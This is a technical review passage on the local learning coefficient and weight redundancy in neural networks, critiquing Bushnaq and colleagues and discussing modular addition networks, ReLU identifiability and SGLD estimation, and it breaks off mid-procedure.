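Bushnaq and colleagues give the crossover as $c^{1/4}$, which would be 0.56. This must be an error, because the coefficient at ε = 0.01 would then be close to 1/2 instead of 1/4. Their formula for the volume at small ε also has c² in the denominator where it should have c. Neither error affects the two limiting values, but using the printed crossover to choose ε would give a value wrong by a factor of several thousand.

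A finite ε doesn't discount every shallow direction, though. For the loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂², the low-loss region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ(ε) is 1 at every scale, however weak the second term. The second weight is discounted only if something else limits how far it can move. At ε = 0.01, the ellipse extends past a ball of radius 1, and the effective parameter count within that ball is about one. In a ball of radius 1,000, the count is two. As ε goes to zero, any small enough ball gives the same coefficient, but at a finite loss scale researchers have to choose and report the ball's radius as well as ε.

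### Choosing the loss scale

Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of ε as an open problem, but suggest that it should depend on the question being asked. For example, a researcher who trains several networks on the same task from different random starts could set ε to about the variance between them, treating differences of that size as noise.

This suggestion works less well for rare behaviour. Suppose some of a network's weights matter for only one input in a million, where they change the output by 1. Deleting that behaviour adds 0.000001 to the behavioural loss. At ε = 0.0001, weights with and without the behaviour count as equivalent, even though the behaviour may be what the researcher is looking for. A dataset in which the behaviour is common would fix this, but building one requires knowing about the behaviour in advance.

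If ε is too large, the effective parameter count stops making sense because it can exceed the number of weights. For example, a model might have one weight, w, and output w/√(1 + w²), which levels off as w grows. At w* = 0 the behavioural loss is w²/(1 + w²), and λ(ε) is 1/(2(1 − ε)). The effective parameter count is close to one for small ε but reaches two at ε = 0.5, because the loss also levels off and a small increase in ε then admits many more values of w.

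Researchers who estimate the LLC of a language model already choose a loss scale, even if unintentionally. Their samplers visit each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L}$ near the minimum, where n is the number of samples and β is the inverse temperature. The average excess loss of the weights they visit is about λ/(nβ), so increasing β tenfold makes the scale ten times finer. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe β as a resolution dial for this reason. They split the statistics of text into patterns, or modes, ranked by strength, and prove under certain assumptions that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. The estimates therefore describe the landscape for a simplified version of the data. Chen and Murfet think this also explains why estimates can be reliable for networks that are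 not quite at a minimum.

Another option is to measure the volume of equivalent weights directly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume of a region around the trained weights in which the KL divergence stays below a cutoff. The volume keeps information that λ(ε) discards. For example, the losses 100w² and 0.01w² both have λ = 1/2, but at any given ε the second has 100 times as much low-loss volume.

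Such constant factors become irrelevant as ε goes to zero, but they can be large at realistic values of ε. Fixing one more direction multiplies a region's volume by roughly √ε, which makes it about 100 times smaller at ε = 0.0001. Making a region 3% wider in each of 300 directions enlarges it by a factor of about 7,000. A slightly wider region can therefore contain more equivalent weights than one with a lower λ. This makes the volume better than the coefficient for estimating how likely a random draw is to land on equivalent weights, though the coefficient is better for counting redundant directions.

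### Is the behavioural coefficient ever lower?

Bushnaq and colleagues claim that the LLC of the behavioural loss is always at least as high as that of the training loss. They argue that reproducing every output is a stricter requirement than reproducing the average loss. If they were right, the usual estimates, which use the training loss, would give a lower bound on the effective parameter count.

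For squared error, we can check this by expanding the training loss around w*:

$$L(w) - L(w^*) = L_B(w) + \frac{2}{n}\sum_x \big(f_w(x) - f_{w^*}(x)\big)\cdot\big(f_{w^*}(x) - y(x)\big),$$

where y(x) is the correct output. If the network fits every data point, the last factor is always zero. The excess training loss and the behavioural loss are then the same function, and the two coefficients are equal. With noisy data, it is enough for the network's errors to average out to zero at each input.

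Otherwise the sum can have either sign. In the model with outputs cos t and sin t, it is negative and exactly cancels the behavioural loss, so the training loss is flat and its coefficient is lower, as the claim says. But the sum can also be positive. Take a model with one weight and one data point, whose output is w² and whose target is −1. It can't produce a negative number, so the best it can do is w = 0. The training loss is

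$$(w^2 + 1)^2 = 1 + 2w^2 + w^4.$$

The excess is quadratic near the minimum, which gives λ = 1/2. The behavioural loss is (w² − 0)² = w⁴, which gives λ = 1/4. The behavioural coefficient is lower, so the claim is false.

The argument fails because λ depends on how quickly the loss rises around the equivalent weights, not only on which weights are equivalent. Here both losses have their only minimum at w = 0. But at ε = 0.0001, the behavioural loss stays within ε of its minimum until w is 0.1 from zero, and the training loss only until w is about 0.007 from zero. A small change in w barely changes the output, but it increases an error that is already large, so the training loss rises much more than the behavioural loss.

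The example is contrived and doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. But it means that a coefficient estimated from the training loss can be too high or too low as a measure of behavioural redundancy, unless the network fits its data closely.

### Fewer things to explain, more ways to write them

The nominal number of weights minus 2λ_B(ε) measures how many weights are redundant, and 2λ_B(ε) measures how much is left to explain. When the coefficient is low, more of what someone sees in a given network's weights is arbitrary, but there is less function to describe once they have removed the arbitrary part. For example, when the task of the attention head from earlier needs a rank of only 32 instead of 64, more of the head's weights are redundant and its effective parameter count is lower.

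Comparing λ between networks of different sizes is a poor way to compare their ambiguity. A network with 20,000 weights and one with a million could both have an effective parameter count of 10,000. There would be the same amount to explain in each, but the first would have 10,000 redundant weights and the second would have 990,000.

Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a non-redundant representation of the network, accurate up to the loss scale ε, would need 2λ_B(ε) parameters. This can't be true in general, because the rank-32 head's effective parameter count exceeds the number of values needed to specify its function, and the count for the network that computes w₁w₂²x isn't a whole number when both weights are zero. The conjecture is more plausible where the equivalent weights form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it.

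*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes a small network for which this count is exact. The network compresses six input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, using 12 weights and six biases. In one solution, it places five of the features at the corners of a pentagon and ignores the sixth. This solution has λ = 7, so 14 of the 18 parameters are effective. One of the four redundancies comes from rotating the whole pentagon, and the other three come from the ignored feature's two weights and bias. When the network arranges all six features in a hexagon, λ rises to 8.5, so 17 parameters are effective and only the rotation is redundant.

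The coefficient alone is also not enough to identify which mechanism the same network has learned. The hexagon and a variant of the pentagon both have λ = 8.5, although the hexagon's loss is 0.048 and the variant's is 0.062.

### Solutions the coefficient cannot count

λ describes how volume shrinks around one setting of the weights, so it contains no information about equivalent settings elsewhere. A model that computes w²x gives the same function at w = 1 and w = −1. Counting both settings doubles the low-loss volume at every ε, which leaves the exponent at 1/2. The different orderings of a layer's neurons also multiply the volume by a constant and don't affect λ.

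Leaving out reorderings matters little for interpretation, but λ also doesn't count distant weights that produce the same outputs by a different method. Its value at one solution would be the same whether there were no such alternatives or thousands.

One could still compare λ across solutions. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that this can distinguish algorithms. The paper studies Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules, and gives each entry in the table some probability of being misread. Ordinary programs then become points in a continuous space of noisy programs, and the loss around each point depends on which combinations of misreadings change the output. One of the programs checks whether a string contains the letter A. Its table can vary in 30 directions, but the loss curves upwards in only four of them. Of the other 26 directions,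 24 are errors that have no effect on their own, and two are combinations of errors that cancel out to second order.

In this setting, two programs that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients. Murfet and Troiani show that programs with built-in error correction tend to have low coefficients. If a program recovers from any single misreading, all terms of the loss below fourth order vanish, so the loss near it rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance. The low-loss region therefore contains a ball of radius proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With 30 directions, λ is then at most 30/4 = 7.5, compared with a general limit of 15. A low λ can thus come from extra machinery that makes a program robust, and an interpreter has to explain that machinery too.

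A difference in λ doesn't prove that two solutions use different algorithms either. The network w₁w₂²x computes the zero function if either weight is zero. Its λ is 1/2 when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and 1/4 when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, but in both cases the network just multiplies x by zero. Murfet and Troiani also stress that the geometry depends on the machine that runs the program. If that machine recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of executing it, the structure of that part no longer affects the loss.

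### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known case of trained networks that seem to solve the same task by different algorithms. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Many of these networks represent each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two points, just as moving a clock's hour hand 6 hours on from 8 takes it past 12 to 2. To add angles, the network has to multiply parts of the two inputs together, which the attention mechanism can do.

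The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, and that of 11 and 3 towards 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and 7 and 1 are opposite ends of the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, as if the circle were cut into slices. This needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, but no multiplication.

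The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the exact centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, even though the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. With 59 numbers no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close. This weakness is visible in the logits, the scores that a network gives to each possible answer c. For numbers a and b, and a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle θ apart, they are

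$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(\theta(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\big(\theta(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos\big(\theta(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%. The clock network was also 100% accurate.

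For each individual circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also moved networks from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm by weakening the attention mechanism until it mixed its inputs in fixed proportions. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength, and some networks at intermediate strengths seemed to combine the two algorithms.

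Measuring λ at a trained clock network would not reveal that pizza networks exist. The behavioural loss would treat the two networks as different, because it compares full outputs and their logits differ, unless the loss scale were so coarse that much of the variation in the logits counted as noise. The two networks implement different functions that give the same final answers, so they represent ambiguity about how to perform the task rather than rival explanations of one set of weights.

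In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that there are two algorithms. They analysed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, along with hundreds of their own. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle and looked at the inputs to each group as a whole. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, these inputs formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. Adding points on a circle, as the pizza algorithm does, produces this shape. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

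This evidence is about the inputs to the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on logits and gradients. Both sets of measurements can be correct. The clock network's logits did depend much less on the distance between the two numbers. The question is whether this difference is enough to make it a different algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks run the same algorithm, which uses several circles to narrow down the answer in different ways and then combines the results, much as the Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders. They compare the remaining differences to those between two versions of the same search algorithm that store their data differently. On that view, a difference in λ between a clock network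 and a pizza network would reflect how each one implements the algorithm, and researchers would still have to decide whether that counts as a different mechanism.

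## Structural arguments: what inside a network makes its weights redundant

The learning coefficient is a single number for a whole network, so researchers can't use it to determine which weights are redundant or why. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three causes of redundancy inside the network: linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLU neurons that switch on and off together. They don't claim the list is complete. All three follow from the form of the Hessian of the behavioural loss.

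### The Hessian at the original weights

Differentiating the behavioural loss twice gives two terms. One contains the difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's, which is zero at the original weights. The other contains only first derivatives, so the Hessian's entry for two weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ is

$$H_{ab} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_x\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial w_a}\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial w_b},$$

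where k runs over the network's outputs. This is a Gram matrix of weight gradients, the rates at which the outputs respond to each weight. In a direction v, the curvature of the loss is

$$v^\top H v = \frac{2}{n}\sum_x\sum_k\Big(\sum_a v_a\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial w_a}\Big)^2.$$

A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero. An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that a small move along its eigenvector does not change, to first order, any output on any input in the dataset.

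Each weight gradient is a product of two factors. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the activation $a_j$ of neuron j in one layer and adds the result to $p_i$, the total input (or preactivation) of neuron i in the next. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_i}\,a_j.$$

The first factor is an entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the preactivations. Linear dependence in either factor makes the weight gradients linearly dependent, which gives the Hessian zero eigenvalues.

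We can count each kind of redundancy in a small network with six inputs, one hidden layer of four ReLU neurons, five outputs and no biases. It has 6 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 44 weights. Rescaling gives one free direction per hidden neuron, or four in total, so the effective parameter count is 40 if nothing else is redundant.

### Linearly dependent activations

Suppose the sixth input is the sum of the first two on every example in the dataset. If we add t to a neuron's weights on the first two inputs and subtract t from its weight on the sixth, its preactivation changes by t(x₁ + x₂ − x₆), which is zero. We can choose a different t for each of the four hidden neurons, so there are four free directions. In general, each linear dependence among a layer's activations gives one free direction for every neuron in the next layer. The weights can move any distance in these directions, because the preactivations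 don't change.

Exact dependence is rare in real networks, but approximate dependence has a similar effect at a finite loss scale. Suppose the activations have a typical size of σ in some direction. Changing a weight that reads this direction by δ changes a preactivation by about σδ, which adds roughly σ²δ² to the loss. The weight can move by about √ε/σ before it adds more than ε to the loss. At ε = 0.0001 and σ = 0.01, it can move by about 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat directions with σ below √ε as redundant.

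These directions are free only on the dataset. If the totals in the sixth column are wrong for some new input, the value of t affects the output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that training usually includes weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Since t has no effect on the training loss, weight decay moves t towards the value that gives the smallest weights. At that value, the neuron doesn't respond to the part of a new input that lies in the direction missing from the training data.

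### Linearly dependent Jacobians

Some combination of preactivations may also have no effect on the outputs. The simplest case is a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. If the fourth hidden neuron is like this, its six incoming weights can change without affecting any output. In general, each linear dependence in the Jacobians gives the Hessian one zero eigenvalue for every neuron in the previous layer.

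But these directions may not be completely free, because this time the preactivations change, and the outputs may change at second order, as in the earlier one-weight model with output w².

Zero eigenvalues can also interfere with each other. Suppose the fourth neuron's incoming weights are zero as well as its outgoing ones. The Hessian then has a zero eigenvalue for each of the neuron's 11 weights. The incoming weights can change freely while the outgoing ones stay at zero, and vice versa, but changing both changes the outputs, as in the loss w₁²w₂². If the inputs vary in all directions, the loss grows like r²s², where r is the length of the vector of six incoming weights and s is the length of the vector of five outgoing ones. The volumes at these lengths are proportional to r⁵ and s⁴, so the zeta function has poles at −6/2 and −5/2, and λ = 5/2. Five of the neuron's weights therefore count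 as effective and six as redundant, although all 11 eigenvalues are zero.

### Synchronized neurons

Suppose the first two hidden neurons are on for exactly the same inputs in the dataset. They contribute nothing when they are off, and when they are on, they multiply the input by a 2 by 6 matrix of incoming weights and then by a 5 by 2 matrix of outgoing weights. As in an attention head, we can multiply the first matrix by an invertible 2 by 2 matrix C and the second by its inverse. C has four entries, so there are four free directions. Two of them rescale each neuron separately, as for any ReLU neurons, and the other two mix the neurons. The new neurons keep the same firing pattern if all the entries of C are non-negative, because a sum of positive preactivations is positive and a sum of negative ones is negative.

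Bushnaq and colleagues call a set of neurons with the same firing pattern a synchronized block. A block of k neurons gives k² free directions, whereas k unsynchronized neurons give only k. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) contains an equivalent count for networks with one hidden layer, in which a block with $n_0$ inputs and $n_2$ outputs contributes $k(n_0+n_2)-k^2$ dimensions. Here, $k = 2$ and $n_0+n_2 = 11$, so the block's 22 weights contribute 2 × 11 − 4 = 18 dimensions.

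Small networks can have more redundancy than this formula predicts. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* gives an expected dimension of 18 for one case with three inputs, four neurons and three outputs. In this case, two neurons are on for all the data, a third is on for one half and the fourth for the other half. The network multiplies each half of the data by a different 3 by 3 matrix. The two matrices have 18 entries in total, but they differ only through the third and fourth neurons, so their difference has rank at most two and its determinant is zero. This extra condition leaves at most 17 dimensions.

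The sources can also overlap, so adding their counts may count some directions twice. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by replacing k² with s², where s is the number of dimensions that the block's preactivations span, but this removes too much. Suppose two neurons share a single input that is always positive, and have positive incoming weights and five outputs. There are 12 weights, but five slopes determine the function, so seven directions are free. Five of these, one per output, exist because the two activations are proportional. The other two come from rescaling each neuron. The correction gives only 5 + 1² = 6, because the preactivations span one dimension. If the neurons' outgoing weights are linearly independent, a block adds ks directions, which is two here and gives the correct total of seven.

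In the network with 44 weights, the preactivations of the synchronized pair span two dimensions, so the pair still adds four. Assuming the data are varied enough to distinguish the neurons that aren't synchronized, the total is as follows:

| Cause | Free directions | Not already counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth input is the sum of the first two | 4 | 4 |
| First and second neurons are synchronized | 4 | 4 |
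| Third neuron can be rescaled | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth neuron has outgoing weights of zero | 6 | 5 |
| Total | | 14 |

One of the fourth neuron's six directions is already in the first row. The effective parameter count is 44 − 14 = 30.

Attention heads can be synchronized too. If two heads in a layer mix tokens in the same proportions on every input, they act as one head of twice the width. For heads of width 64, this raises the number of free directions in their value and output matrices from 2 × 64² = 8,192 to 128² = 16,384.

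Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe a cause that isn't among these three. In a deeper network, a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next might never be on at the same time. Small changes to the weight between them then have no effect, because on every input either the first neuron's activation or the second neuron's Jacobian entry is zero. Their product is therefore always zero, even if neither the activations nor the Jacobians are linearly dependent.

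### From free directions to missing connections

Free directions would matter more for interpretability if removing them made a network simpler to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues prove a result of this kind for dependent activations and synchronized neurons. They rewrite the network so that at least one pair of variables in adjacent layers is unconnected for each parameter that these make redundant, beyond the redundancy from ordinary rescaling.

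The first step uses the dependent activations. Because the sixth input is the sum of the first two, we can add each neuron's weight on the sixth input to its weights on the first two, and then set the weight on the sixth to zero. This removes four connections without changing the preactivations on the dataset.

The second step replaces synchronized neurons with combinations of themselves. Suppose that, ignoring the other inputs, the first two neurons have preactivations 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂. From their activations a₁ and a₂, we can define new variables a₁ − a₂ and 2a₂ − a₁, which equal x₁ and x₂ when the neurons are on. Each new variable connects to one input instead of two, so two more connections disappear, which matches the two directions that mix the neurons. Repeating both steps layer by layer rewrites the whole network.

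A missing connection in this construction doesn't always mean that two variables are independent. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, both neurons are on and the second new variable is −1. If x₁ falls to −3, both neurons switch off and that variable becomes zero, so it depends on x₁. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that the change of variables can be moved inside the ReLU. That works if the change of variables has only non-negative entries, but here the ReLU would turn −1 into zero. The new variables reproduce the network's behaviour if we keep the original on/off signal, but that signal depends on both inputs.

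The first step is also arbitrary. We could have removed the first or second input instead of the sixth, because any one of them can be calculated from the other two. Each choice removes four connections, so removing redundant weights leaves the explanation ambiguous here, with three equally sparse descriptions of the same function that differ in which inputs the network uses.

The construction also requires the dependence and synchronization to be exact. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to approximate cases would be cumbersome, and propose using the interaction basis in practice instead.

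### Why modular networks might be more degenerate

A network is modular if it consists of parts that have little effect on each other. Modular networks would be easier to interpret, since a researcher could study one part at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that modular networks should also tend to have lower learning coefficients. If they are right, and if training favours low coefficients, it should also favour modular networks.

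Suppose a network has two modules with separate inputs and outputs, and we hold the weights connecting them at zero. The behavioural loss is then L₁ + L₂, where each term depends only on one module's weights. The Bayesian integral of $e^{-n(L_1+L_2)}$ is therefore a product of two integrals. One shrinks like $n^{-\lambda_1}$ and the other like $n^{-\lambda_2}$, so the coefficient of the whole network is λ₁ + λ₂. Moving along a free direction in one module doesn't affect the free directions in the other.

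Connected modules don't have this guarantee. Suppose the first module computes a variable v that the second one uses. A change to the first module's weights may preserve its own outputs but alter v, which disturbs the second module. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues add a term to the first module's loss that penalizes changes to v. This term can raise the coefficient but can't lower it, so each connecting variable may remove some free directions.

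The cost should depend on the strength of the connection. If v reaches the second module through a weight w, changing v by Δ adds about w²Δ² to the loss. Keeping this below ε requires |Δ| to be less than √ε/w. If Δ could otherwise range up to 1, the connection leaves a fraction √ε/w of the possible values. We can compare connections by the logarithm of this fraction, setting the cost of a connection with w = 1 to one:

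$$\text{cost}(w) = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\varepsilon}/w)}{\log\sqrt{\varepsilon}} = 1 - \frac{2\log w}{\log\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.0001, a connection of strength 1 leaves one hundredth of the values and counts as 1. A connection of strength 0.1 leaves a tenth and counts as 0.5. Two such connections through separate variables leave a tenth of a tenth, or one hundredth, so together they count as much as one connection of strength 1. A connection of strength 0.01 or less counts as 0.

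Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using this rule to divide a network into modules so that the connections between them have the lowest total penalty. They regard it as a rough starting guess, because it assumes that the connecting variables restrict the weights independently and that equally strong connections have equal penalties. The resulting modules also depend on the loss scale, ε. At ε = 0.000001, a connection of strength 0.1 has a penalty of two thirds, so two of them have a larger total penalty than one of strength 1.

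However, the rule describes the volume of low-loss weights, not the coefficient λ(ε) as they define it, which is the slope of log V against log ε for a fixed network. The fraction √ε/w is proportional to √ε for any w, so every connection above the threshold adds the same amount to the slope, and two connections of strength 0.1 add twice as much as one of strength 1. The derivation avoids this by writing w as a power of ε, which makes the connection weaker as the loss scale becomes finer. The rule may still be useful for finding modules, but it isn't a formula for the change in the effective parameter count.

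A more serious gap, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, is that the argument keeps the weights between modules fixed. Those weights may have free directions of their own, which could interfere with the free directions inside the modules. There can be many such weights. If we split the earlier network into two modules, each with three inputs and two hidden neurons, and give three outputs to one and two to the other, 22 of its 44 weights run between the modules.

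A linear network with two inputs and two outputs shows how this can undermine the conclusion. It multiplies its input by two matrices, both equal to the identity, so it consists of two separate modules that each copy one input. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees multiplies the first matrix by the rotation and the second by its inverse. The function stays the same, but each hidden variable now mixes both inputs, so the network no longer has separate modules. The rotation is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates on the space of weights, so when all eight weights can vary, λ is 2 for both versions and the modular one has no advantage.

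ReLU networks don't generally allow such rotations, so modularity might still lower λ in them. Bushnaq and colleagues say they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an offsetting advantage, but they accept that the solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ may not be modular. The argument is a reason to look for modules in trained networks, but not evidence that they exist.

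### When a function determines its weights

Mathematicians have asked how much of a network's weights can be recovered from its function alone. One of their tools is the functional dimension, the largest rank that the matrix of weight gradients reaches on any finite set of inputs. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) measures redundancy by subtracting the functional dimension from the number of weights. On a large enough dataset, this difference is the number of zero eigenvalues of the behavioural Hessian, so it is an upper limit on the redundancy that λ measures. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the difference can vary between two sets of weights that compute the same function.

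The most complete answer is for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies the function

$$f(x) = d + \sum_i a_i\tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

For almost all weights, the reorderings and sign flips mentioned earlier are the only changes that preserve the function the network computes. The exceptions are networks that could compute the same function with fewer neurons. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that this happens only when a neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, when a neuron has an incoming weight of zero and so outputs a constant, or when two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, possibly with both signs flipped.

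A spare neuron has three weights, a, b and c, and the number of free directions depends on why the neuron is spare. If a = 0, then b and c are free, which gives two directions. If b = 0, then a and c are free as long as d compensates for the constant, which also gives two. If the neuron duplicates another one, only the split of the outgoing weight between them is free, which gives one. Farrugia-Roberts proves that in a network with a spare neuron, a path of straight segments connects any two weight settings that compute the same function, and the function stays the same along the path.

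A spare neuron therefore provides paths between different orderings of the neurons, which are otherwise isolated points. To move a neuron into the spare one's place, we first copy its incoming weight and bias to the spare neuron, which has no effect while the spare neuron's outgoing weight is zero. We then gradually transfer the outgoing weight, and finally set the old neuron's incoming weight and bias to zero. Three such moves swap two neurons, with the spare neuron as temporary storage. Farrugia-Roberts shows that seven straight segments are enough to connect any two equivalent settings if the function needs at most half of the available neurons.

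Networks with spare neurons make up a vanishingly small part of weight space, but training doesn't sample weights at random. Farrugia-Roberts notes that training may favour solutions that need fewer neurons, and that the results hold approximately for weights close to such a solution.

ReLU networks are harder to analyse. The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined along folds. Each neuron can create a fold where it switches on or off. Folds from the first layer are straight, and those from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. In a suitable network, we can tell which layer each fold belongs to from how the folds bend, and recover the weights from the folds' positions. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) use this to prove that for every architecture with one output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer and no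 layer wider than the one before, there is a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. The theorem doesn't cover certain degenerate alternatives, such as networks whose weight matrices don't have full rank.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends this to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have a width of at least two, without excluding degenerate alternatives. Each architecture has a whole region of weight space where the only redundancy comes from reordering and rescaling. The highest possible functional dimension is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. With biases, the small network from earlier has 53 parameters and four hidden neurons, so its maximum is 49.

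This means redundancy beyond rescaling isn't inevitable in a ReLU network. It depends on where in weight space training ends, which the theorem doesn't determine. The theorem also assumes that we know the function for every possible input, so there may be more redundancy on a finite dataset.

Removing spare neurons doesn't always remove the redundancy either. Grillo and Montúfar construct a region of weight space in which no neuron can be removed, but the weights can still change in ways other than rescaling without changing the network's function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a complete description of equivalent weights for typical three-layer networks with a bottleneck, a narrow layer that restricts what later layers receive. Some of this redundancy comes from interactions across layers, so examining pairs of adjacent layers isn't enough in deeper networks.

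### Redundancy in trained networks

These arguments establish what can make weights redundant, but not how common each cause is in practice. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measures how many directions activations occupy in the middle layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using 10 million activation vectors of each type. The effective rank, an estimate of how many directions carry much of the variation, is about 60% of the width for the attention layer's outputs and about 90% for the outputs of the layer's neurons and for the model's running vectors.

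Later layers take as input the running vectors to which the model adds the attention outputs. These vectors vary in nearly all directions, so linear dependence among the attention outputs probably frees far fewer of the weights in later layers than the figure of 60% suggests. Effective rank also doesn't measure how much each direction affects the output, so it can't replace a count at a chosen loss scale.

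In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measure redundancy from all causes together. They rank the eigenvectors of a trained network's behavioural Hessian by their effect on the outputs, then rebuild the weights from the top k, starting from zero or from the weights before training. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k that brings performance within a chosen tolerance.

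In their first experiment, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network of fixed width. While the student is narrower than the teacher, each extra neuron raises the recovery rank by about 10.8. Once the student is wider, each extra neuron raises it by only 1.7, although it adds 21 parameters. Rescaling would make only one of those 21 redundant, so nearly all the redundancy in the extra neurons must have other causes. But the slowdown disappears at very strict tolerances.

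In networks that classify handwritten digits, by contrast, the recovery rank is a small fraction of the parameter count but grows roughly in proportion to it as the networks get wider, even though accuracy hardly changes. Matveev and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the extra width adds directions that affect the network's behaviour. A wider network isn't necessarily more redundant relative to its size.

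They also tried removing individual weights or whole neurons, without retraining. In the student networks, the number of parameters they had to keep continued to grow after the student became wider than the teacher, while the recovery rank nearly levelled off. Most of the redundancy is therefore spread across combinations of weights, so a search for unused weights or neurons would miss it. Recalculating the output weights after removing neurons closed much of the gap between the parameter count and the recovery rank.

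The recovery rank is an imperfect substitute for the effective parameter count. Rescaling neurons doesn't change λ, but it does change the leading eigenvectors, so the rank can differ between networks that compute the same function. Weights rebuilt from a few eigenvectors can also be far from the original weights, where the Hessian no longer describes the loss well. Both experiments also used small networks.

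The eigenvectors are also unlikely to be easier to interpret than the original weights. Each one can combine weights from the whole network, and describing it takes as many numbers as the network has weights. Matveev and colleagues leave open whether other coordinates could remove the same redundancy and have a short description.

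## Calibration studies: how the coefficient is estimated and how far to trust it

Researchers estimate λ for a large network by randomly disturbing its trained weights many times and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means many nearby weights do almost as well as the trained ones, so λ is low.

### From the free energy to an average loss

Lau and colleagues start by solving the free energy formula for λ. To leading order, λ is the free energy minus nLₙ(w*), divided by log n. But the free energy is an integral over all the weights near w*, which nobody can compute for a large network. In 2013, Watanabe found a method that needs only an average instead.

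We first add an inverse temperature β to the integral:

$$Z(\beta) = \int e^{-n\beta L(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The earlier volume calculation, with nβ in place of n, gives −log Z(β) ≈ nβL(w*) + λ log(nβ) plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to β is nL(w*) + λ/β. Differentiating the integral directly gives n E[L(w)] instead, where E is the average over weights drawn with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L}\varphi$. The two must agree, so

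$$\lambda \approx n\beta\,\big(\mathrm{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big).$$

Watanabe sets β = 1/log n, which makes n E[L(w)] equal to nL(w*) + λ log n, the leading part of the free energy.

The choice of β matters because the loss on the data differs randomly from the true loss, which the derivation ignores. Suppose a model has one weight, the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and the true mean is zero. On n data points with mean x̄, the average loss of the sampled weights is 1/(2nβ) above the loss at x̄, and the loss at the true mean is x̄²/2 above it. Multiplying the difference by nβ gives an estimate of 1/2 − βnx̄²/2. Since nx̄² is 1 on average, the average estimate is (1 − β)/2. At β = 1 this is zero, although λ is 1/2. At β = 1/log n with a million data points, it is 0.46.

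In practice w* is the minimum that training found. Here that minimum is x̄, so the estimate is exactly 1/2. Lau and colleagues worried that choosing w* this way uses the training data twice, but they saw no adverse effect in their experiments.

### The sampling procedure

The standard sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Without a restraint it would wander away from w*, so Lau and colleagues add a pull of strength γ towards the trained weights. An estimate takes five steps:

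1. Start at w* and choose nβ, γ and a step size η.
2. Draw a mini-batch, a small random part of the data, and compute its loss $L_m$ and the gradient.
3. Change the weights by
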